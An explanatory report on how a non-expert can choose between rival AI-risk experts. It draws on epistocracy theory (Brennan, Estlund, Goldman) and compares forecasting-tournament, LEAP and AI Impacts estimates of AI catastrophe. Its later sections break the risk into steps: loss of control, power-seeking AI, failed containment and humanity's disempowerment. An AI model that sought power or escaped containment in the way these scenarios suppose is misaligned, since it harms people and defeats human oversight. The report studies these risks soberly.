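# Identifying the Relevant Experts When AI Risk Experts Disagree

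## Why does rule by the knowledgeable need a way to recognise them?

Epistocracy is a political system that distributes power partly or wholly by knowledge or competence. A democracy gives every adult one vote, while in an epistocracy people who know more about politics, or reason better about it, have more say over what the state does. Plato's rule by philosophers is the ancient version. Modern versions are milder, and most of them resemble the democracies they would replace.

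The best-known recent defender of rule by the knowledgeable is Jason Brennan, an American philosopher who wrote *Against Democracy* (2016). In *Return of the Philosopher King?*, a draft chapter posted on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he grants Aristotle's point that no philosopher kings are available and proposes several less ambitious institutions. One is weighted voting. In the version Brennan described in the Los Angeles Times (2016), everyone has one vote, and citizens who pass a test of basic political knowledge, such as the citizenship exam, get extra ones. John Stuart Mill had a similar idea in the nineteenth century, with education as the measure. Another is a veto council, a separate body that may strike down laws passed by the elected legislature and is open to any citizen who can pass a competency test. As Kogelmann (2022) explains in *Finding the Epistocrats*, this council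 could not make laws, issue decrees or appoint anyone to office. Kogelmann also mentions a narrower proposal by Bryan Caplan to give the US Council of Economic Advisers a veto over "uneconomical" legislation.

Brennan motivates epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, by comparing electorates with juries. A defendant has a right not to be tried by a jury that ignores the evidence, cannot follow it, or takes a bribe. An electorate can fail in the same ways, and its decisions affect people who did nothing to deserve them, so Brennan concludes that people have a right to a competent electorate. He leaves partly open whether an epistocracy would govern better, since nobody has tried the forms he finds most promising.

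All of this assumes that somebody can tell the competent from the incompetent. That is easy enough for the contents of a citizenship exam, because the examiners have an answer key that almost nobody disputes. There is no such key for the risk that artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity. People who study that risk for a living, machine learning researchers who do the technical work on AI systems, and forecasters with good records on other questions all have some claim to be the knowledgeable ones, but their estimates are far apart.

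### The premise about recognition

David Estlund, the philosopher who gave epistocracy its name, opposes it, but he has also given the clearest account of the reasoning behind it. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, breaks the case into three claims, which he calls tenets:

1. The truth tenet: there are true standards for judging political decisions, and they do not depend on the procedure that produced the decision.
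2. The knowledge tenet: some people, relatively few, know those standards better than others do.
3. The authority tenet: their better knowledge justifies giving them political authority over everyone else.

The first two tenets are weaker than they may seem. "True" is used in a minimal sense. If gender discrimination is unjust, then it is true that gender discrimination is unjust, and nothing more follows about the nature of morality. The knowledge tenet requires only that some people are significantly better than others, not that anyone is infallible or even very good. Estlund grants both tenets but rejects the third, arguing that being right does not by itself entitle anyone to rule.

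Brennan agrees that the authority tenet is false, but says he does not need it. He replaces it with what he calls an anti-authority tenet, which holds that when some citizens are ignorant, incompetent or morally unreasonable about politics, that justifies reducing or removing their power over others. This changes who has to justify what, but anyone applying the new tenet would still have to work out which citizens are incompetent.

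The three tenets don't establish that anyone can identify the better knowers. Estlund is explicit that the knowledge tenet is only that better knowers exist, and that no two people need agree on who they are. He opens his book with a similar remark from Mill, that the wiser of two people has a claim to greater weight, but "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is." An epistocracy therefore needs a further premise to work in practice. In his 1993 essay *Making truth safe for democracy*, Estlund states as a fourth tenet that enough of the people who lack the knowledge must be able to recognise the people who have it.

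Part of the reason is practical. The wise are unlikely to reach power unless many people know they are wise, and once in power they need some willing support to get anything done. They could get both power and support through force or deception, but the problem then becomes one of moral legitimacy, which is where Estlund thinks the case for epistocracy fails.

Estlund considers, but does not rely on, the argument that outsiders cannot recognise experts at all, because they could confirm an expert's knowledge only by reaching it independently, and would then not need the expert. He is probably right not to rely on it, since a car owner who knows nothing about engines can tell a good mechanic from a bad one by whether the car runs afterwards. Estlund's reply to the mechanic example is that the customers all want a car that runs, whereas people disagree about the goals of politics. That reply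 applies poorly to AI catastrophe, because nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be a failure. The problem there is that observers cannot check experts' claims against the outcome, which will come, if it ever does, too late to help anyone choose an adviser.

Kogelmann points out that epistocracy doesn't require the ignorant to identify the knowledgeable. A government agency with a staff of specialists could write and mark the exam. He doubts that this would work either, because on his account political competence includes the motivation to vote morally, which an exam cannot detect. The agency proposal has some force for general political knowledge. For AI catastrophe, however, someone would still have to identify the experts to staff the agency. The candidates would come largely from the groups that disagree about the risk, and an agency of AI risk specialists would presumably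 write a different exam from an agency of forecasters.

People who reject epistocracy still face a smaller version of the same problem. A minister who appoints a scientific adviser on AI, for example, has decided whom to believe. In *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, Landa and Pevnick observe that epistocratic arrangements are widely rejected partly because people will reasonably disagree about who counts as epistemically superior. They also argue that representative democracy is best defended as a special kind of epistocracy, because well-designed institutions can select unusually competent officials.

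### What an expert is

The word "expert" has several senses, and confusing them makes the dispute about AI harder to follow. The standard distinctions come from the epistemologist Alvin Goldman, whose *Experts* (2001) begins by separating being an expert from having the reputation of one. A reputational expert is someone widely believed, rightly or wrongly, to be an expert. Grundmann, in a later chapter also titled *Experts*, adds that reputation is neither necessary for expertise, since some geniuses go unrecognised, nor sufficient, since charlatans can have it too. Titles, posts and press coverage are direct evidence only of reputation, and whether they are also evidence of expertise is a further question.

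Goldman's definition of a real expert has three parts. An expert holds more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than the great majority of people do. The expert must also know a substantial number of truths in absolute terms, so being slightly less wrong than everybody else is not enough. Finally, the expert must be able to use this knowledge to find true answers to new questions. Grundmann illustrates the second part with the phrenologist Franz Gall, who was never an expert on personality, even in his own day, because nobody can competently read personality from the shape of a skull. A subject can therefore have no experts at all, and one group might forecast AI catastrophe better than its rivals without being experts.

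Goldman then distinguishes two kinds of question within a subject. Primary questions are the ones the field exists to answer. Secondary questions concern the state of the evidence and what prominent people in the field think of it. An expert in the strong sense knows a great deal about both. An expert in the weak sense may know only about the secondary questions. Such a person has read the literature and can explain every argument and say who holds it, but may still be mostly wrong about the primary questions. If two such people hold sharply opposed views on the primary questions, and one is largely right and the other largely wrong, both are experts in the weak sense but at most one is an expert in the strong sense.

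Weak expertise on AI catastrophe is fairly easy to confirm, because an interviewer could find out in an afternoon whether someone knows the main arguments and objections. But someone deciding how worried to be, or what to regulate, wants an expert in the strong sense, and who counts as one depends on who is right.

Studies of AI forecasts often use "expert" in a further, purely administrative sense. They report the views of "domain experts", meaning people the organisers chose for their published or professional work on a given risk. Meeting this recruitment criterion does not guarantee expertise in the strong sense, and a domain expert on AI risk need not have done any machine learning research.

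Superforecasters have a different kind of claim, since they are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two. The category grew out of work by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent about two decades collecting predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic affairs for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that they did poorly on average, and that simple statistical rules, such as projecting the recent trend forward, did about as well or better. A research agency of the US intelligence services then ran a series of forecasting tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Tetlock's team entered with thousands of volunteers, scored their accuracy, and named roughly the top 2 percent "superforecasters". They earned the label by predicting other things well, not by studying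 AI.

### Choosing between rivals without knowing the answer

A novice here is someone who cannot judge the disputed claims directly and must instead judge the people who make them. Levy (2024) notes in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that people can become expert in only a very small number of subjects, because they lack the time and often the ability to master more. A distinguished chemist may be as much a novice about AI as anyone else. Goldman stipulates that his novices remain novices at least until they have to decide, so advising them to study the subject is not an option.

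Goldman's novice/two-expert problem arises when two people who both claim expertise give a novice incompatible answers. Can the novice, while remaining a novice, be justified in trusting one more than the other, and on what basis? Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help: the rivals' arguments for their own views and against each other's, the agreement of other experts with either side, appraisals of the rivals by people placed to judge their expertise (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

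Scientists have an easier version of this problem. A physicist can judge another physicist by checking how well the other's opinions about physics match her own. Goldman, following Philip Kitcher, calls this calibration. Novices cannot calibrate because they have either no opinions on the subject or none worth relying on.

Judging experts by whether they agree with us is tempting but circular. Suppose a man has felt tired for months and has decided that his thyroid is to blame. One doctor agrees. Another finds nothing wrong with his thyroid and suspects he sleeps badly. He concludes that the first doctor is better because she got the diagnosis right. He has learned nothing about either doctor, because he judged their skill by his own opinion about his thyroid, which is what he had gone to have checked. Philosophers call this begging the question, which means assuming what you are trying to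 establish.

In this report, a test of expertise is circular if only someone who already holds a view on the disputed question can accept it. One example is "ignore the forecasters, because anyone who rates the danger from AI that low cannot have understood it." Another is "ignore the AI risk specialists, because anyone who rates it that high has lost touch with reality." Such tests may seem obvious to the people who use them, but they give an undecided person no reason to take either side.

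Other areas do have tests without this defect. In Goldman's example, a juror hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other about a crime. The juror does not know who did it, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is, and can see why those facts matter without having an opinion about the culprit. The tired man could have done something similar by asking how the two doctors' earlier patients had fared.

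In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI domain expert gave a 3% chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A novice who wants to defer to whichever group knows better needs a way to identify that group without first judging which estimate is closer to the truth.

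## How far apart are the groups on AI catastrophe?

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI domain expert thought extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times as likely as the median superforecaster did. The ratio was far larger for extinction by 2030 and smaller for catastrophes short of extinction. Machine learning researchers, whom the organisers did not recruit as a separate group, have since estimated the probability of a broader outcome, and their figure is higher than either group's figure for extinction.

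### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how the organisers asked domain experts and superforecasters about AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens, along with dozens of shorter-term questions. They paid participants partly for persuading each other.

The 169 participants were almost certainly 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams gives 89 superforecasters in a companion post on biological risks. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results jointly with the Institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but those results include answers from 88 superforecasters. Most of the experts were not AI experts. Only 30 AI domain experts answered the question about AI catastrophe, and 29 answered the one about AI extinction.

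Experts applied to take part. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The experts were volunteers, not a random sample of any profession, and many were connected to the effective altruism movement. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

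Over the tournament's four stages, participants made their own forecasts and then refined them in teams. Each team summarised its members' main arguments for higher and lower forecasts, and the organisers gave prizes for good written reasoning.

Rewarding forecasters for accuracy is harder when the outcome won't be known until 2100. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave their own probability and also predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, earning a higher score for more accurate predictions of those forecasts. The hope is that working out what careful people will conclude takes much the same effort as working out the answer. But the scoring rewards predictions about other people, so it doesn't directly penalise participants for careless forecasts of their own for 2100.

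The two main AI questions used strict definitions. AI catastrophe meant AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or roughly 800 million people today. The extinction question used the 5,000-person threshold already mentioned. A future in which billions of people survive but have lost all control over their affairs would count as neither.

Hadshar reports that the median probability of AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among AI domain experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. For extinction by 2100, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Hadshar describes the experts' figures as around four times as high for catastrophe and around ten times as high for extinction, but the medians give ratios of 5.6 and 7.9.

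The ratios are much larger for earlier dates. Experts put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 1.1% and superforecasters put it at 0.03%, a factor of 37. For 2030, experts gave 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000, and superforecasters gave one in a million, a factor of 200. The catastrophe question shows the same pattern, with a factor of 35 for 2030 and about 7 for 2050. The largest ratios are less reliable, because few people have practice in telling one in a million from one in a hundred thousand. Still, the two groups disagreed about the next few years as well as about the end of the century. Few participants changed their minds during the tournament, so discussion did little to narrow the gap.

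Answers to a follow-up question after the tournament seem to explain part of the gap. The organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI systems that could fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. Superforecasters then raised their estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, which Hadshar notes is more than a fourfold increase, and AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from the headline medians because only some participants answered.) For extinction by 2200, superforecasters gave 3% and AI experts gave 7%, little more than a factor of two apart.

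That conclusion is less certain than it looks because the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, asked for the probability of human extinction without specifying AI as the cause. With no assumption about AGI, the median estimate for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1% among superforecasters and 6% among domain experts across all fields. Participants who took the follow-up question literally may not have raised their estimates. Others had just spent months arguing about AI and may well have read it as a question about AI. We can't tell from the medians alone which reading participants used.

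### Disagreement inside the groups, and on other risks

A median doesn't show how much the members of a group disagree with each other. Hadshar gives separate figures for the participants who scored in the top fifth on reciprocal scoring. Five of the AI domain experts were in that fifth, and their median for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, so at least three of them gave 0.24% or less. That is below the typical superforecaster's estimate, while at least half of all the AI experts gave 3% or more. The sixteen superforecasters in the top fifth had a median of 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for superforecasters as a whole. The groups therefore overlap, and a person's group is an imperfect guide to their estimate.

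The expert median is also less reliable than the superforecasters' because it comes from only about 30 AI experts. The organisers published confidence intervals, and a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted how narrow they were. For extinction from all causes, the upper bound was only two to five times the lower bound, depending on the group. Another commenter replied that the intervals show the uncertainty in each group's median forecast, not how unsure each forecaster was.

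The two groups also disagreed about other dangers. Domain experts gave a median estimate of 20% for catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 6% for extinction, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, so pandemics fell somewhere between.

That ranking uses percentage points, and the gaps compare somewhat differently as ratios. Nuclear experts put extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, according to a commenter on the announcement, while superforecasters put it at 0.074%. The difference is less than half a percentage point, compared with 2.6 points for AI, but the experts' figure is more than seven times the superforecasters', almost the same ratio as for AI. People who gave high numbers for AI also tended to give high numbers for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Some of the dispute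 about AI may therefore be a more general one about how fragile civilisation is, or about how to assign probabilities to events that have never happened.

Percentage points matter more to someone deciding how much to spend on each risk, and by that measure AI does stand out. But the groups agreed more about spending than their probabilities suggest. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters may have considered AI risk underfunded at the margin even though they thought an AI catastrophe unlikely.

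The range is wider still outside the tournament. Among the estimates Hadshar collects for comparison, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2120, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave 1.9% for AI extinction by 2100. Fodor's estimate for 2120 is 0.0005%, which is 20,000 times lower than Ord's. Ord's definition is broader than extinction, which explains some of the difference but probably not most of it.

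### Machine learning researchers

The largest body of evidence on what machine learning researchers think comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 and identifies them by their publications. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) went to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers from a wider set of publication venues. Most of these researchers work on improving AI systems' performance, and the surveys did not require them to have studied the risk of catastrophe.

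The question most often quoted from these surveys asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered that version in 2023.

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the main figures. The organisers emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake. The median answer to the extinction or disempowerment question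 was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When the organisers combined three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

The mean is nearly twice the median because a minority of respondents gave very high answers, while about half answered below 10% and nobody could go below zero. An answer of 80% affects the median no more than an answer of 11%, but it raises the mean much more. The published shares allow a rough estimate of the minority's effect. Suppose the 49% who answered below 10% averaged 3%, and the 25% who answered between 10% and 25% averaged 13%. The remaining 26% would then have to average about 52% to produce the reported mean of 18.2%, and their answers would account for nearly three-quarters of that mean. The averages of 3% and 13% are guesses, but somewhat different guesses give much the same result.

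The right figure to quote depends on the purpose. The median describes a researcher in the middle of the profession, while the mean is closer to what an outsider would get by treating each respondent as equally likely to be right and averaging their answers. A newspaper that reports the mean as what "the average AI researcher believes" misleads readers, because most respondents gave a lower number.

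The median doubled from 5% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The mean is probably the better guide to how much opinion moved. People tend to answer this kind of question in round numbers such as 1%, 5% or 10%, so a few changed answers can shift the median from one round number to the next. In the combined 2024 answers, only 51% of people gave 10% or more, so a slightly different sample could easily have produced a median of 5% again.

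According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think it probably also under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, recorded with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts and that those with something to say were more likely to agree. The interviews show that some people inside the companies hold such views, but they are little guide to how common those views are.

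The machine learning researchers' 10% and the tournament's 3% and 0.38% are answers to different questions, so they don't show that the people who build AI are more worried than the people who study its risks. The AI Impacts question has no end date and counts permanent disempowerment, while the tournament's question stops at 2100 and excludes it. Someone could consistently give 10% to the first question and 0.38% to the second.

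### What has happened since 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the closest thing to a continuation of the tournament. Its monthly surveys follow experts, superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Its experts are a broader group than the tournament's and include computer scientists, economists and technologists, many of whom would not call themselves specialists in AI risk.

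The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results. As in the tournament, catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, but panelists answered separately for different rates of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The figures were 1% and 5% for 2050, and 0.08% and 1% for 2030.

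An overall estimate would presumably fall between the estimates for the two scenarios, depending on how likely each one is. If so, the LEAP experts are less worried than the AI domain experts of 2022, whose median was 12% with no assumption about the speed of progress. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has become less worried, because the Institute drew the two groups from different populations. A panel with many economists might have given a lower figure in 2022 as well.

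The Forecasting Research Institute's written summary gives only the experts' medians for this question, so it does not show whether superforecasters have moved towards the experts. It gives all three groups' answers on a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave that a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. If superforecasters still give low numbers for global catastrophe, they must think the step from dozens of deaths to hundreds of millions is very unlikely. Panel members disagreed about that step in their written reasoning, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before anything reached the 10% threshold.

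A question about AI's importance, which the panel answered twice, provides better evidence of narrowing. It used the statistician Nate Silver's scale, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026, using only people who answered both times. The experts' average expectation for 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them halved in nine months, mostly because superforecasters moved faster. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

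The two groups now expect similar things of AI as a technology, but they may still disagree about catastrophe by a factor of five or more. A technology can be as important as electricity without killing 10% of humanity, and the LEAP figures published in prose so far do not include a superforecaster median to compare with the 2.13% from 2022.

### Dates for artificial general intelligence

One obvious explanation for the 2022 gap is that the experts expected powerful AI sooner. Hadshar found that the teams argued in their write-ups mainly about whether powerful AI would arrive in time and whether it would have any plausible means of killing so many people.

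That explanation fits the present groups poorly. In the eighth LEAP wave, from April and May 2026, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute's demanding standard for AGI requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, and at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

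Superforecasters also expect a nearer milestone slightly sooner than experts do. The organisers asked when an AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. Superforecasters gave 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. Experts gave that an 80% chance and, if it happens, a 75% chance that AGI arrives by 2065. Treating these medians as one person's forecast gives a 50% chance of AGI by around 2057 without that assumption.

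In the December 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, machine learning researchers put a 50% chance on "high-level machine intelligence" by 2042, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. The date had been 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. But when AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the 50% date was 2098. The two achievements seem nearly equivalent, since an occupation is made up of tasks, and the first sounds harder, yet its date is 56 years earlier. The organisers say they do not know why the difference is so large.

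### How much the wording matters

The Forecasting Research Institute found an even larger effect when it surveyed educated members of the public alongside the tournament. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 5% when they answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds, as "1 in" some number. That is a difference of roughly 750,000 times.

Neither number is likely to measure a settled opinion. When asked for a percentage, people seem to choose whole numbers between 1 and 99, so even those who dismiss the risk answer 1% or 2%. Odds make very small chances easy to express. The examples of unlikely events in the odds version may also have influenced the answers, and commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about whether the format or the examples had the greater effect.

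The commenters also disagreed about how far the finding applies to the tournament. An Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought the format would affect participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that a smaller effect could still be large, since the original was a factor of nearly a million. That is a fair concern about the absolute numbers, and the effect would be worth testing on experts and superforecasters. The format alone is less likely to explain the gap between the groups, because both used the same one. Experts would have to be much more sensitive to it than superforecasters are.

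Small changes in wording have produced odd results among machine learning researchers too. In 2022, AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely AI advances were to cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and the median was 5%. It asked others about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI. That is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so it cannot be more probable than the outcome itself, yet the median was 10%. This may be less irrational than it appears, because different people answered each version and a median that jumps between 5% and 10% will exaggerate a small difference. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a similar spread in the 2023 survey, where between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

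AI researchers can seem much less worried when asked what concerns them than when asked for the probability of a catastrophe. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. In the December 2024 survey, 83% thought AI making it easier to spread false information was a substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. These answers are compatible with a median of 10%, because a person can think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still spend more time worrying about something that is already happening.

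Who answers a question can matter as much as how it is worded. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience an adapted version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a mean answer of 50.5% before the event began, which is about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. People who go to an event about AI risk are likely to be worried about it already. However, the organisers had also added a qualification to the question and replaced free numerical answers with ranges, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the audience.

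LEAP also had a wording problem. One question asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge events, but the Forecasting Research Institute presented the answers as ordinary probabilities of those events. Readers objected in the comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, because the two numbers can differ. Suppose panelists have to predict what share of the panel will say in 2030 that AI progress was rapid. One of them is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid, so she answers 25%. Another thinks there is a 25% chance of progress so fast that everyone will call it rapid, and he also answers 25%. Only the second panelist thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance. The Institute accepted the criticism and revised both the report and the post.

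### The estimates side by side

In the table, groups in rows that share a letter were asked the same question, so their medians can be compared directly. Comparing the C or D rows requires some caution, though. The C rows come from separate samples, and the 2022 sample drew on fewer publication venues than the later two. The D rows are one group's answers under two different assumptions. Rows with different letters differ in the outcome, the deadline or the assumptions, usually in more than one.

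| Group | When asked | Question | Median | Comparable rows | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI domain experts, 2022 tournament | June–October 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% | A | Hadshar |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | June–October 2022 | As above | 2.13% | A | Hadshar |
| AI domain experts, 2022 tournament | June–October 2022 | AI causes extinction or cuts the population below 5,000, by 2100 | 3% | B | Hadshar |
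| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | June–October 2022 | As above | 0.38% | B | Hadshar |
| Machine learning researchers | June–August 2022 | Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no end date | 5% | C | AI Impacts |
| Machine learning researchers | October 2023 | As above | 5% | C | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
| Machine learning researchers | December 2024 | As above | 10% | C | Portfolio |
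| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | AI directly causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100, if progress to 2030 is slow | 2% | D | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | As above, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% | D | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts | May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050 | 62% | E | Forecasting Research Institute |
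| LEAP superforecasters | May–June 2026 | As above | 70% | E | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP members of the public | May–June 2026 | As above | 35% | E | Forecasting Research Institute |

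## Which field of knowledge does a forecast of AI catastrophe belong to?

The chance that AI will kill nearly everyone depends on facts about computing, economics, politics, war and biology, and nobody is an expert in all of them. Anyone choosing between the groups' estimates has to decide which kind of knowledge matters most, and that decision alone can change the answer by as much as the estimates differ.

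### Breaking the estimate into steps

AI risk specialists worry most about people losing control of a very capable system. For that to end in extinction, four things have to happen:

1. Arrival: someone builds AI that is much more capable than people at most tasks.
2. Conflict: some of that AI acts against human interests.
3. Failed containment: people and institutions do not stop it.
4. Lethality: it kills nearly everyone, not just a great many people.

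The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the four, provided that each one assumes the earlier steps have already happened:

P(extinction) = P(arrival) × P(conflict, given arrival) × P(failed containment, given both) × P(lethality, given all three)

The numbers in the following table are invented, and chosen to give totals close to the two medians from the 2022 tournament.

| Step | First panel | Second panel | Who studies this? |
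|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 0.9 | 0.9 | Machine learning researchers, economists |
| Conflict | 0.4 | 0.4 | Machine learning researchers, AI risk specialists |
| Failed containment | 0.4 | 0.1 | Political scientists, security specialists, regulators |
| Lethality | 0.2 | 0.1 | Biologists, military analysts, demographers |
| Product | 2.9% | 0.36% | |

The two panels agree completely about the technology, yet their totals differ by a factor of eight. Combining the first panel's estimate for containment with the second's for lethality gives 1.4%, and the reverse gives 0.7%. If the first panel consists of AI specialists, their knowledge of AI is no reason to prefer their total, because the whole difference comes from steps that belong mostly to other fields.

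An overall estimate doesn't show which steps its author finds likely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) takes published estimates, from about zero for the machine learning researcher Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI will probably kill everyone. It then picks values for four components that reproduce such totals, and describes them as rough guesses. Many other sets of values would fit equally well, so the exercise doesn't show which steps LeCun and Yudkowsky disagree about.

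Asking about each step of an argument separately is more informative. Good Judgment, a company that runs panels of superforecasters, asked one panel to review a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He had estimated a chance of about 5% that by 2070 power-seeking AI would permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, in a way that amounts to an existential catastrophe. By May 2023 the panel's overall estimate was 1%.

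The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to each step in the first half of the argument: that such systems would become feasible (80% against his 65%), that there would be strong incentives to build them (90% against 80%), and that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (58% against 40%). Multiplied together, their probabilities for these steps are twice his.

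The estimates for the second half were very different. The panel gave a 25% chance that the systems would seek power in ways that do serious damage, on the order of $1 trillion, while Carlsmith gave 65%. It gave a 5% chance that this would grow into the permanent disempowerment of humanity (he gave 40%), and a 40% chance that the disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe (he gave 95%). Multiplied together, the panel's estimates for these three steps come to about a fiftieth of Carlsmith's. The last step isn't a forecast in the ordinary sense, because whether it would be a catastrophe for people to lose control permanently but live well is partly a question about values. Neither a forecasting record nor a machine learning paper makes anyone an authority on that.

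### Chains of steps and multiple routes

Yudkowsky calls this way of estimating risks the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that people avoid extreme probabilities, so they give each step a middling one, and the product approaches zero as the steps add up. Ten steps at 70% each give less than 3%, and a sceptic who wants a lower answer can list more steps. Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate of the chances of cryonics working was one of Yudkowsky's examples, defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* but accepts that people can misuse it.

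Another common mistake is to estimate the later steps as though the earlier ones had not happened. If a very capable AI is already acting against its makers, their safety work has failed and somebody has deployed the system anyway. Containing it in that world is probably less likely than a forecaster would estimate when thinking about today's institutions.

The more fundamental objection is that disaster may not need a chain of events at all. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writing as So8res, argues that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that survival requires many things to go right. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. With invented numbers again, if survival needs five things and each has an 80% chance, humanity survives with probability 33%. The habit of giving each step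 a middling probability now makes disaster look likely, so the answer depends partly on which outcome the forecaster breaks into steps.

Despite the objection to multiplication itself, multiplying the probabilities is correct if extinction requires every step and each probability takes the earlier steps into account. The steps must be broad enough to cover every route. "Lethality", for instance, must include pathogens, nuclear war and anything else an AI might use. People who argue from many routes also have a burden of proof. Someone who says that humanity is doomed if time is short, *or* if the technical problem is hard, has to show that each of these would be nearly enough by itself.

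The four steps above omit one route, in which people deliberately use an obedient AI to make a weapon that kills nearly everyone. Suppose both panels give this route a 2% chance, independent of the rest. Their totals would become 4.8% and 2.4%, and the ratio between them would fall from eight to two. Leaving out a route that both sides accept understates the risk and exaggerates the disagreement.

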